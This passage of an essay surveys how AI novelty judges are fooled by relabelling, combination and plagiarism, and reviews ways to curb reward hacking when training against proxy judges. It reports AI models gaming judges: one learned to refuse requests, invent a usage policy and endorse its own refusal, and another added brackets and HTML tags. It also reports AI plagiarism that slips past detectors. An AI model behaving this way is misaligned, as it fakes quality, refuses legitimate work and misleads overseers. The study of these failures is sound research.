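New vocabulary can make an essay look rigorous and also hide where its ideas came from. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. Every measure of novelty therefore compares a text with what the judge has read or can find. An author can raise the score by making the text differ from that material, whether or not it contains a new idea.

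### How judges score novelty

The oldest way to measure novelty is to ask an expert, but the rating reflects how unfamiliar the idea is to that expert. An easy way to raise the rating is to take ideas from work the expert hasn't read. For example, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a case much like Gettier's in the eighth century. Someone sees a dark cloud in the distance, takes it for smoke and concludes that there is a fire. There is a fire, but it isn't smoking yet, and the cloud is a swarm of insects drawn by roasting meat. Few English-speaking referees in 1963 would have known this case. There is no sign that Gettier knew it either, but a language model trained on texts from many traditions could supply dozens of such cases without citing their sources.

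A second method measures the distance between *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar content get similar vectors. For two texts with vectors **u** and **v**, the usual score is

novelty = 1 − cos(**u**, **v**) = 1 − (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₖ*v*ₖ) / (|**u**| × |**v**|)

where |**u**| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

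Researchers differ in which texts they compare. *E.A.R.T.H* (2025) measures how far a rewritten idea has moved from the original. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) compares each new attempt at a programming task with the nearest earlier attempt, with the centre of all earlier attempts, or with every earlier attempt, averaging the results. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) describes a measure that averages the distance to the five most similar earlier abstracts. The choice matters because a copy of one obscure paper is very close to its nearest neighbour but may be far from the average of a thousand papers.

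Style can raise this score too. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns that embedding distances can confuse style with content. Measures that compare short strings of characters are even more sensitive to style. *CreativeBench* (2026) uses one for computer code and acknowledges the concern that renaming things could raise the score.

The third method is to search for earlier work and call the idea new if nothing turns up. Combining positions at random is an easy way to pass. A list of 200 philosophical positions yields 19,900 pairs, and nobody has written about most of them, usually because the two positions have nothing to do with each other. A paper that combines a theory of free will with a theory of what holes are would probably have no predecessor. It would also score fairly well on embedding distance. If the two theories' vectors are at right angles, a text exactly halfway between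 them is at a distance of 0.29 from each.

### An old view under a new name

Thomas Hobbes and David Hume held, roughly, that people act freely when they do what they want and nothing stops them. People could be free in this sense even if earlier events determine everything they do, so philosophers call the view classical compatibilism.

Suppose a language model is asked for an original theory of free will and proposes "volitional transparency", on which an action is free when nothing stops the agent from doing what they want. It then distinguishes *laminar* transparency, in which agents notice the desire they are acting on, from *turbulent* transparency, in which they don't. According to the theory, both kinds of action are equally free and people are equally responsible for them, so the distinction makes no difference to its verdicts.

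A referee who knows Hume well will probably recognize the view and rate its novelty low, while a referee from another specialty may see a new theory with a new distinction and rate it high.

In a toy version of the embedding measure, suppose each vector has only four numbers, which stand for the subject, the traditional terms, the new terms and any new idea.

| Text | Vector | Distance from classical compatibilism |
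|---|---|---|
| Classical compatibilism | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Volitional transparency | (4, 0, 3, 0) | 0.36 |
| A real revision in traditional terms | (4, 3, 0, 1) | 0.02 |

The relabelled view looks far more novel than the real revision. Actual embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such neat meanings, and they place many synonyms close together, so renaming would probably add less apparent novelty.

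Liu and Zhai tested ten novelty measures on papers about AI by changing the collection of earlier work and checking whether a paper's score moved the right way. When they added a paraphrase of the paper to the collection, two embedding measures lowered the paper's score almost every time, though a lowered score can still be higher than an honest paper's. When they instead planted a quarter of the paper's claims across several earlier papers, the same two measures lowered the score for only 66% and 53% of papers. These measures are therefore less likely to catch an author who borrows a little from many sources than one who paraphrases a single source.

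The search method works only if somebody first translates the new terms back into the old ones. A search for "volitional transparency" would probably find nothing relevant, but a search for "doing what one wants without obstruction" would lead to Hume within minutes.

### Experts rate AI research ideas

The main experiments on these measures concern machine learning research, not philosophy. The best known, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now more than two years old. All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models. The system wrote 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them in a tournament. A language model then rewrote the human and AI proposals in the same style.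 Seventy-nine experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing who had proposed what.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Of the 49 researchers, 37 thought of their ideas on the spot, so the human ideas weren't the researchers' best. Reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so optimizing a system for overall ratings would do little to make its ideas feasible.

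Si, Hashimoto and Yang's follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea without changing its central method. The researchers spent an average of about 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts reviewed the papers blind.

| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out |
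|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The AI ideas lost their initial lead in novelty, but the human ideas' small lead afterwards could easily be chance.

The drop in novelty ratings is odd, since carrying out an idea doesn't make it less novel. The reviewers had more information the second time and may have noticed overlaps with earlier work that they would have missed in a proposal. Poor results may also have lowered their opinion of everything else. Liu and Zhai found that such spillover is common. They selected papers that reviewers for ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had unanimously rated high or low for novelty. For at least 93% of these papers, the novelty rating matched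 the decision to accept or reject.

An AI judge can learn the same confusion. One system that Liu and Zhai tested reads a paper alongside a summary of related work. Its scores for technical novelty correlated at 0.69 with the reviewers' scores. When they replaced each summary with one written for another paper chosen at random, the correlation was still 0.68. Evidently the system mostly judged how good the title and abstract sounded, since it made no use of the comparison that novelty requires. A developer who saw only the first correlation would have thought the system was excellent at judging novelty.

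### Looking for the source

Reviewers who rate novelty usually assume that the author isn't hiding anything. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume the opposite. The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents, most produced with Si and colleagues' method, and searched for earlier work with the same content. They gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if a significant part of its method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

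Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed. Counting only the claims these researchers confirmed, 24% of the documents scored 4 or 5, and 36% did when claims were included for which the researchers couldn't be reached. One of the copies was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. It described a method from an existing paper but called a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", much like calling compatibilism "volitional transparency".

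Experts told to find plagiarism may overestimate it. In four cases, the original authors lowered the similarity score by two points or more, and Gupta and Pruthi adjusted their figures accordingly. But the experts also had limited time and must have missed some sources.

Later systems may copy less. In *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026), six experts rated the novelty of plans from multi-step AI systems, and average scores were as high as 4 out of 5 in some fields. But the study didn't check the plans for plagiarism, so its scores have the same weakness as the ratings that Gupta and Pruthi questioned.

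Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately plagiarized. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized 89% of the copies when it was given each proposal together with its source, but only 51% when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. Turnitin, a widely used commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 it received.

This gets worse when a system can try again. If a detector catches each reworded copy 51% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of three versions will pass about 86% of the time.

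Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested newer checks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. They disguised each of 95 recent papers at four levels, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring with a different theoretical starting point, producing 380 proposals. Each check compared a proposal with about 20 earlier papers, with or without the source paper among them. The researchers also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should accept as new, because they weren't in the earlier literature but overlapped with something people published later.

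| Check | Copies rejected, source included | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| Chain of Ideas | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The check from Si and colleagues' system caught every copy, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Liu and colleagues' own check, ClaimNov, compares individual claims instead of whole proposals. That seems sensible, because even very original papers repeat some claims from earlier work.

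The best results in the table are encouraging, but they depend on the source being among 20 papers the check can read. Liu and colleagues didn't test open searches, the step where Gupta and Pruthi's detectors failed. The search would be even harder in philosophy, where the source could be a footnote in Kant or an untranslated book.

### AI judges of novelty

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how stable AI judges are when they assess novelty. They paired ideas from top-rated conference papers, which reviewers had praised as original, with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in a single attempt. They then asked six AI models which idea in each pair was more novel.

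Removing one sentence from the instructions changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 56% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by more than 50 points. The sentence told the judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. A verdict counted as correct if it picked the human idea as the more novel one. A computer science professor checked 30 of the pairs, mostly ones a strong judge had got wrong, and agreed every time that the human idea was more novel. The instability would be a problem even if the professor was mistaken, since opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

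Showing the judges related papers helped less than one might expect. In one case, a judge agreed with the human reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel, but after reading papers that presented each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as "a direct combination of existing ingredients". In another case, a judge correctly recognized an idea as a mixture of known components, but decided it was novel after reading related papers. Specialized tools don't clearly do better than general-purpose models. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) reports that one purpose-built novelty checker's scores had a correlation of 0.384 with expert ratings of 93 ideas, compared with 0.385 for GPT-5 Mini's.

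AI judges may also overrate AI ideas. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, had models read the background to published computer science papers and propose research questions. AI judges often rated these questions more novel than the papers' own, whereas human experts preferred the papers' questions. The experts found many of the generated questions too narrow or too close to a single source. Part of the judges' preference may come from the scoring method, which compared the best of five generated questions with one human question. If all six were equally good and no scores tied, a generated question would score highest five times out of six.

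Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, checked AI-generated ideas about machine learning against papers published over the following 30 months. Ideas scored well if they matched papers that got many citations or appeared at good venues. Ideas that an AI judge had rated as more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29). Some of those ideas may have been too original for their time, but a simpler explanation is that the judge rewarded ideas that merely sounded novel.

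### Original one by one, alike in bulk

Novelty scores can be accurate for each essay and still fail to detect repetition across essays. Suppose a model writes 100 essays that all reconcile Kant with utilitarianism in the same unusual way. If the first is new relative to the published literature, so are the other 99, because the literature contains none of them. Their average novelty score is the same as for 100 essays that each have a different new idea. Training could therefore lead the model to repeat one successful formula without losing reward.

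Si and colleagues had their system generate 4,000 ideas on each topic. After they removed every idea whose cosine similarity to an earlier one was above 0.8, only about 200 remained. Gupta and Pruthi found that the titles of AI proposals had only about three quarters of the spread of the titles of human papers on the same topics.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked at what the ideas have in common. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a few earlier studies that probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those studies to nine AI models and asked for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then classified each human and AI idea by why it seemed worth pursuing and how it would contribute.

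| Type of idea | Human papers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by a gap between separate areas of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Contributes mainly by synthesis or unification | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

The models most often came up with ideas by making connections. Any one of these ideas could be reasonable, and a reviewer who saw only that one would have no reason to object. However, unlike the human authors, the models were prompted to find gaps across the papers they had been given, which may have encouraged them to make connections.

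Studies of other kinds of writing have found similar results. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. It also cites an experiment in which Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that argumentative essays people wrote with a model trained on human feedback were more alike than those people wrote alone. Of these studies, this experiment is probably the closest to philosophy.

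Different models also tend to give similar answers. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett showing that on standard creativity tasks, AI answers were more alike than human answers, even after the researchers allowed for similarities in structure. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but the ideas of different models stayed within the same range. Models from five companies, each asked for a new theory of free will, may therefore produce fewer than five distinct theories.

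Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the strongest version of this claim in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had reported that models' metaphors for time fall into two clusters, but they re-examined it and found no such pattern. They also point out that answers to the same question naturally resemble each other more than answers to unrelated questions do, and that this accounts for much of the reported sameness. Some extra similarity remained after they corrected for this, and prompting reliably increased variety. Their objection applies to Si and colleagues' count of duplicates, which has no human baseline, but not to the comparisons with human answers to the same task.

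### When a new label is a real contribution

A judge who penalized every new name and every combination would reject some excellent philosophy. In 1865, John Stuart Mill noted that someone who says "I saw some of your children today" suggests that they didn't see all of them, although the words don't mean that. About a century later, Paul Grice called such suggestions *implicatures* and explained them with general rules of cooperative conversation.

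Grice's term "implicature" was worth introducing. Some philosophers had argued that the English word "and" means more than the "and" of formal logic, because "they had a child and got married" suggests an order of events. Grice's theory implies that the order is only an implicature, since a speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction. If he was right, much of the dispute about the meaning of "and" was really about what speakers suggest.

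Combinations can be just as valuable. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls combined the old idea of a social contract with the modern theory of rational choice. He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. He concluded that they would allow inequalities of wealth only if these benefit the worst off. Neither the contract tradition nor the theory of rational choice implies that conclusion alone. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar set-up to argue for maximizing average well-being instead, so the combination also gave opponents a precise step to disagree about. The AI judge that dismissed an idea because its parts already existed could have dismissed Rawls for the same reason.

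A distinction can also change how people classify a case. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt considered a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. On the classical view, the addict takes the drug freely as long as nothing gets in the way. Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about which desires to act on, and concluded that this addict doesn't act of their own free will. By contrast, removing "laminar" and "turbulent" from the essay on volitional transparency wouldn't change how any action is classified or whether any conclusion follows.

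It therefore helps for a judge to ask what someone can infer, settle or classify differently after accepting the new idea. But a model could learn to answer that too. For example, it could declare turbulent actions only half free, which would change the verdict on thousands of cases. The judge would still need to ask why failing to notice a desire makes an action less free. Frankfurt had a reason that his opponents could take seriously: the addict is moved by a desire they would rather not have.

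## Methods for keeping a proxy informative

If developers keep training a model against a judge, giving the judge better questions helps only temporarily, so they may also need to optimize less.

### Stopping early and staying close

In the worked example with rare tricks, it was best to stop at batches of about 70 essays, but the proxy score did not show this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, concludes that developers need evidence of quality that is independent of the score they are optimizing. In one case Wahi describes, new instructions raised the rate at which a judge accepted a model's explanations of software defects from 23.1% to 80.0%. The instructions made the model use the judge's preferred vocabulary but did not make it more accurate at identifying defects.

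In philosophy, the independent evidence would probably have to come from people. They would only need to rate a sample, which makes this more practical. If experts rated 50 essays at each of 20 points during training, at ten minutes per essay, the work would take about 170 hours. Automatic warning signs can also help. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a detector of reward hacking that developers used to decide when to stop training on general instructions. GPT-4 judged the resulting answers to be better than those from a model penalized for drifting from its starting point. The self-internalization gap might serve the same purpose where a rubric exists.

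The drift penalty is the more common method. It reduces the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence, so a change in behaviour has to raise the reward by more than it raises the penalty. The evidence for it is mixed. In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to fool a small AI judge of school mathematics by adding brackets and HTML tags. A KL penalty largely prevented this, although the paper's own method gave a better final result. But Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left the penalty out of their main experiments because it hadn't improved performance. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early.

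A limit on drift also gives the least protection against bad habits the model already has. Suppose a model hedges its conclusions until they are empty in 10% of its essays, and a developer allows a KL divergence of 2 nats per essay. The model can then do this in 90% of its essays, which takes only about 1.8 nats. A trick that starts in 0.1% of essays could reach at most about 39% under the same limit. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, the heavy-tail result shows that even a tiny divergence can be enough to exploit them.

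*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes penalizing individual answers that look unusual. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those the reward model can score reliably, so the system lowers its score. With this correction, best-of-*n* selection kept improving as *n* grew. In philosophy, the correction could penalize original arguments, which are also unusual, and miss vacuous ones that look typical.

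### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed limiting optimization with a *quantilizer*. It ranks possible outputs by their proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%, instead of taking the best. The outputs come from a base distribution that people consider reasonably safe, such as essays by a model that imitates human philosophers.

If the quantilizer picks from the top fraction *q*, no output can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. This gives a guarantee for any cost that is never negative, even one nobody has thought to measure:

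expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / *q*

A quantilizer that uses the top 10% of the base distribution does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one that uses the top 1% does at most 100 times as much. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

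The table applies the idea to the earlier example, in which one essay in 1,000 is a trick that the judge badly overrates. Its figures use the same assumptions.

| Fraction kept | Largest share of tricks the cap allows | Actual share of tricks | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 59% | −0.3 |

Best-of-100 selection has the same cap as a quantilizer that uses the top 1%, because generating 100 essays can't make any essay more than 100 times as likely to turn up. It also gives about the same quality here. Unlike best-of-n selection, a quantilizer doesn't select more strongly when it has more essays to choose from. If a user generates 10,000 essays and picks at random from the top 100, the average quality is about 0.9, compared with −1.2 for the highest-scoring essay.

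How much the cap helps depends on the base distribution. If 20% of a model's essays are vacuous and the judge scores them highly, they could fill the whole top 10%, and the cap would not prevent it. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a developer trains a new model to imitate a 10% quantilizer's outputs and then quantilizes again, outputs can become 100 times as likely as under the original model after two rounds and 1,000 times after three. This matters for proposals in which each generation of AI philosophers grades the next.

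Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee on overall performance also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an output. Without that limit, only plain imitation of the base distribution has a guarantee. A philosophical judge can miss the merit of an original argument, and if it ranks the argument below the top 10%, the quantilizer will never choose it.

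Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the proxy was misleading. In one, a jumping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but its score measured only how far it leaned forward. A system that maximized the score fell over. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations. In all three tasks they did better than the system that maximized the proxy, but they did clearly better than plain imitation in only one. In a pinball game, the only task for which the guarantee held, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

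Softer selection has had modest results elsewhere too. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots that chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, favoring those with higher scores. The better settings were about 8 to 9 points above no selection, but very soft selection lost most of this gain, and no single setting was always best. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a method for tuning how strongly to select, but a developer would still need some trusted ratings to use it in philosophy.

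These methods all limit the damage a bad judge can do, but they don't improve the judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining limits on drift with changes to the reward itself.

### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric lets a model earn the same reward with the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested a simple way to make the rubric less predictable. For each question, training works as follows:

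1. The program randomly drops a set share of the rubric's criteria, but always keeps at least three.
2. The model writes 16 answers.
3. An AI judge grades every answer on the full rubric, but the reward counts only the criteria that remain.
4. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. All 16 answers face the same criteria, so their rewards are comparable.
5. At the next training step, the program makes a new random choice.

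Dropping criteria at random requires no extra work from the judge. To see why it might help, suppose one essay beats its rivals on a single criterion worth 5 points, and another beats them on five criteria worth 1 point each. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of one half, both essays lead by 2.5 points on average. But the first essay leads by either 5 points or nothing, while the second nearly always keeps some of its lead. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for an answer that depends on one trick than for an answer that is better on many criteria. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, not an established result.

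They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions from separate tests. The table shows the results for the largest model. Undeserved credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

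| Domain | Criteria dropped | Peak score from the stronger judge | Average score in steps 400–600 | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

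Dropout hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the model without dropout lost 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, and the model with 50% dropout lost 16.4. Without dropout, late answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. The gains in science were largest on criteria covering comparisons, limitations and impact, which are closer to what a philosopher would want than examples are.

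Dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none in medicine, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most was worse still. Yang and colleagues suspect this weighting concentrates pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Dropout works less well when several criteria reward nearly the same thing. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes them all half the time, and this raised the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Nearly all these results come from single training runs, though the direction was fairly consistent across sizes and domains.

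The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria on average. A philosophical rubric would need to be nearly as long, with distinct criteria, since a random half of a rubric with four criteria leaves out too much. Dropout also can't correct a weakness that the judge has on every criterion. If a confident tone makes the judge more lenient, a model will benefit from sounding confident whichever criteria remain.

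Developers can also add criteria as problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) did this for clinical counselling and creative writing. One penalty, added ten steps into training on creative writing, was for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue". A similar penalty may be useful for philosophy. However, a person or model has to notice a bad habit before developers can penalize it.

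### Separate judges

Developers can use a held-out judge to check whether a model has improved or has only learned to get high scores from its training judge. This works if the two judges make different mistakes.

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate the verdicts of a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, and then trained other models against the small judges. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring also got very high marks from GPT-OSS-120B. But after enough training, an 8-billion-parameter model was earning its marks by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that its refusal was appropriate.

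The small judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they unsurprisingly had the same weakness. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative writing section of a public test, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Liu and colleagues had even added a judging rule against answers designed to get high scores. Anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the problem, so people should read some of a system's best-scoring essays, even if many AI judges have approved them.

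Requiring several judges to approve each essay helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 34% of bad essays. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept only 4% of bad essays. But if 30% of bad essays have a flaw that no judge can detect, all three will accept at least 30%. Training then increases the share of essays with that flaw. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that groups of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because the members tend to make similar errors. Groups worked better when their members had been pretrained separately.

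In philosophy, it would make sense to combine judges who are likely to have different blind spots, such as a logician, a historian of philosophy, someone who rejects the essay's main assumption, and AI models from different developers. Essays they disagree about would deserve a closer look. Requiring unanimity would risk rejecting good essays, because good philosophy often has at least one able opponent.

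Developers should also test each judge on cases they didn't use to design it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge of code reviews that agreed with human labels on 80% of the small set of cases its developers had tuned it on, but on only 51.9% of the full set. A held-out judge can similarly stop being an independent check. If a developer tries 20 training methods and keeps the one the held-out judge scores highest, that judge has become part of the selection.

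### Combining proxies

An author can often score higher on one proxy by sacrificing something that another proxy measures. For example, hedging makes a position more coherent by removing its content, so a developer could require both coherence and content.

In the mere addition paradox, a simple measure of content is how many of the three comparisons a position settles: A with A+, A+ with Z, and A with Z.

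| Position | Consistent | Comparisons settled | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original four claims | No | 3 | No |
| Four hedged claims | Yes | 0 | No |
| Reject anti-repugnance | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| Reject transitivity | Yes | 3 | Yes |
| The fewer people, the better | Yes | 3 | Yes |

The two tests rule out hedging, but they don't show which of the remaining positions is right. The last one is consistent and extremely precise. It ranks A first and A+ and Z equal, because A+ and Z have the same number of people. It also implies that an empty world is better than any populated one, however happy its people are. A system that optimized only for coherence and content could easily settle on a theory like this, because simple false rules that meet both requirements are very easy to find.

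The developer can also stop an author from making up for a total lack of one quality with more of another by multiplying the scores, or taking the lower of the two, instead of averaging them. Suppose a tautology scores 1 for coherence and 0 for content, while a serious theory with some unresolved tensions scores 0.6 and 0.3. The tautology has the higher average, 0.5 compared with 0.45, but multiplying the scores gives the tautology 0 and the theory 0.18.

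Each added proxy makes the easiest shortcuts harder to take. Expert approval would rule out the view that fewer people are always better, and a novelty test would rule out a plain restatement of Hume. But by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument, optimization will still tend to sacrifice whatever none of the proxies measures. A paper on a chmess-like question could pass every test, and so could a theory with a false premise that all the experts accept.

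### Planting flaws

A developer can measure a judge's false-positive rate by giving it arguments with known flaws. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith suggests deliberately writing subtly bad philosophical arguments and finding people who don't notice the mistakes. Researchers could then test whether AI assistance or debate helps those people judge the arguments better.

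Philosophy does have some flaws that nearly everyone recognizes once somebody points them out. For example:

1. Necessarily, if God knows that you will drink tea tomorrow, you will drink tea tomorrow.
2. God knows that you will drink tea tomorrow.
3. So necessarily, you will drink tea tomorrow.

The conclusion that you will necessarily drink tea doesn't follow. The first premise rules out only worlds where God knows you will drink tea and you don't, so there could still be a possible world where you drink coffee and God knows that instead. If the second premise were that God *necessarily* knows you will drink tea, the argument would be valid, though that premise is much harder to believe. An experimenter can give the judge both versions and ask whether each conclusion follows. The valid version is needed because a judge that rejects every argument will also catch every planted flaw.

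This method works best for invalid steps, invented quotations and misreported views, where there is an answer to look up or derive. It works less well for false premises, since philosophers may not agree that a premise is false. It also can't measure how often a judge misses flaws that nobody has thought to plant, and those may be the flaws that training produces.

The number of tests limits what a good result can show. If a judge accepts none of 100 planted flaws of one kind, its false-positive rate for that kind could still be about 3%. That may be low enough for a journal, but a training run with a million answers can find and reinforce the flaws that get through. The developer should therefore repeat the test during training with flaws taken from the model's latest essays, which are also the flaws with the highest exposure.

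Carlsmith also suggests creating artificial domains where answers can be checked. Researchers could build a simulated civilization, have AI systems debate what a policy would do there, and then run the simulation to find out. This would be a better test for judges of political arguments than for judges of metaphysical ones.

### Rediscovering past advances

A more ambitious test is to give a system only the texts that existed before a philosophical advance and see whether it makes the advance. For example, researchers could ask a model trained on nothing later than 1962 to look for problems with the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If it came up with cases like Gettier's, this would be some evidence that it can do original philosophy. Researchers could also check whether their proxies rank such a case above the model's other ideas. A coherence score would fail this check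 if it ranked a tidy defence of the old definition higher.

The main difficulty is contamination. Current language models were trained on thousands of discussions of Gettier, and telling a model to ignore them doesn't remove what it has learned. Training a new model on old texts avoids this only if the texts are dated correctly. A scanned edition of a 1940 book may have an introduction from 1980 that describes how later philosophers responded to it. There is also much less text from before 1963, when Gettier's paper was published, than there is now, so a model trained on it might fail because it is generally weak, not because it is bad at philosophy.

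Even correctly dated texts can contain much of the answer. Bertrand Russell had already used a stopped clock in 1948 as an example of a true belief that isn't knowledge. A model that applied his example to justified true belief would be doing something useful, but it would have less to work out than someone starting from nothing.

Carlsmith considers a related test in which people who can't evaluate a subject themselves try to use an AI to reproduce results that appeared after its training data ends, or that researchers deliberately kept out of that data. He has in mind fields such as string theory and cryptography, and thinks the test could also work for narrow philosophical questions where experts broadly agree. Recent work mostly avoids contamination from training data, but philosophers take decades to decide which papers were advances. Older cases are more settled, but the list of advances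 records what the profession came to approve, so a test based on it would penalize a system that made a discovery the profession missed.

### Training where answers can be checked

Developers could train a model without any philosophical proxies. They could instead use mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers eventually become available, and hope that this training improves the model's reasoning about philosophy.

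Carlsmith's 2025 essay develops this hope in more detail, though he mainly discusses AI safety research. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first aims to improve a number. The second is ordinary science and mathematics, where experiments and proofs constrain what researchers can believe. The third is *conceptual research*, which includes philosophy. It has neither check, and he considers humanity's record of evaluating it fairly weak.

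He argues that developers should first automate the empirical work, because they can tell whether it is good. They could then have AI systems run huge numbers of experiments on evaluation methods, and use the best methods to automate conceptual research. Some experiments would test ways of judging finished work, such as debate, and others would study the process that produced it.

Carlsmith gives the example of a murder suspect, Bob, who gives the police a detailed and consistent alibi. The investigator believes him partly because the story is consistent and partly because Bob probably couldn't have invented it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A philosophical theory's coherence is likewise weaker evidence if its author was rewarded for consistency.

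Researchers can study the process by testing how a model's abilities carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If the model does well, that is some reason to trust it on level 3. Carlsmith points out that this doesn't work if the model is deliberately misleading its testers.

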